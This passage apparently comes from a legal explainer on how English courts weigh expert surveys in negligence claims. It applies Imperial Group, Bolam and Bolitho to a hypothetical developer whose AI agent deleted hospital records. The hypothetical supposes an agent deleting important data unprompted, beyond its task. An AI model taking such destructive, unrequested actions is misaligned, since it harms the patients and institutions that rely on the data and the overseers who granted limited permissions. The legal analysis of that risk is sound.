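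Hearsay is admissible in English civil courts, so objections to a survey are more likely to concern its method. In *Imperial Group v Philip Morris* (1984), Mr Justice Whitford said that a party relying on a survey must disclose how many surveys it carried out, how it conducted them and all the answers. Without this disclosure, a party could commission five surveys and show the judge only the most favourable one. He also disapproved of leading questions and of questions that push people into speculating about something they would not otherwise have considered.

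### A survey for the hospital case

A useful survey for the running case would start with people who had tested AI agents that could change or delete important data, or who had approved or blocked the release of such agents. They would need to have done so in the year before the developer released its agent. If there were only 400 such people, the researchers should invite all of them rather than a sample. They could question academics who study these tests as a separate group, so that the judge could see whether the two groups agreed.

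The parties should agree on a one-page description of the agent, its permissions, the test results and any warnings in the logs. It should leave out the developer's name, the loss of the records and who is paying for the survey. An expert appointed by the court or chosen jointly by the parties should run the survey. D could help draft the questions but should not collect the answers, because D is a witness for one side.

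| Question | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| What tests and safeguards did your company use for its last comparable release, and when? | What developers customarily do |
| Would you have released this agent on these results? | What other practitioners would have done |
| Would it have been acceptable for a competent colleague to release it, and why? | Whether there is a responsible body under *Bolam* |
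| What would an extra precaution have cost in time and money? | Whether ordinary reasonable care required it |

The researchers could send each of four versions of the description to 100 experts. The versions would differ in whether the agent needs a person's approval to delete files and whether the developer has run a propensity evaluation. The responses would show whether experts accept the developer's decisions in combination, not just one at a time.

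Companies may tell their staff not to reply. Participants at a workshop held alongside the 2023 survey noted that information a company has disclosed about risks could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. The court-appointed expert would therefore need to keep names and employers confidential, while still recording how many companies the answers came from, because fifty replies from one company would be evidence of only that company's practice.

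Suppose 100 people receive the version matching the real facts, 60 reply, and 6 of those say the release was acceptable. Support among all 100 could be from 6% to 46%, depending on what the other 40 think. The six might be enough for a responsible body in England if they are competent, but if they all work for one company, the judge should ask whether they reached their views independently. Under *Bolitho*, she would also need to know whether they had considered the risk that the agent would delete records unprompted. The court-appointed expert could ask whether any of the six would give evidence. If none would, the developer should find another expert who considers the release acceptable and can defend it under questioning.
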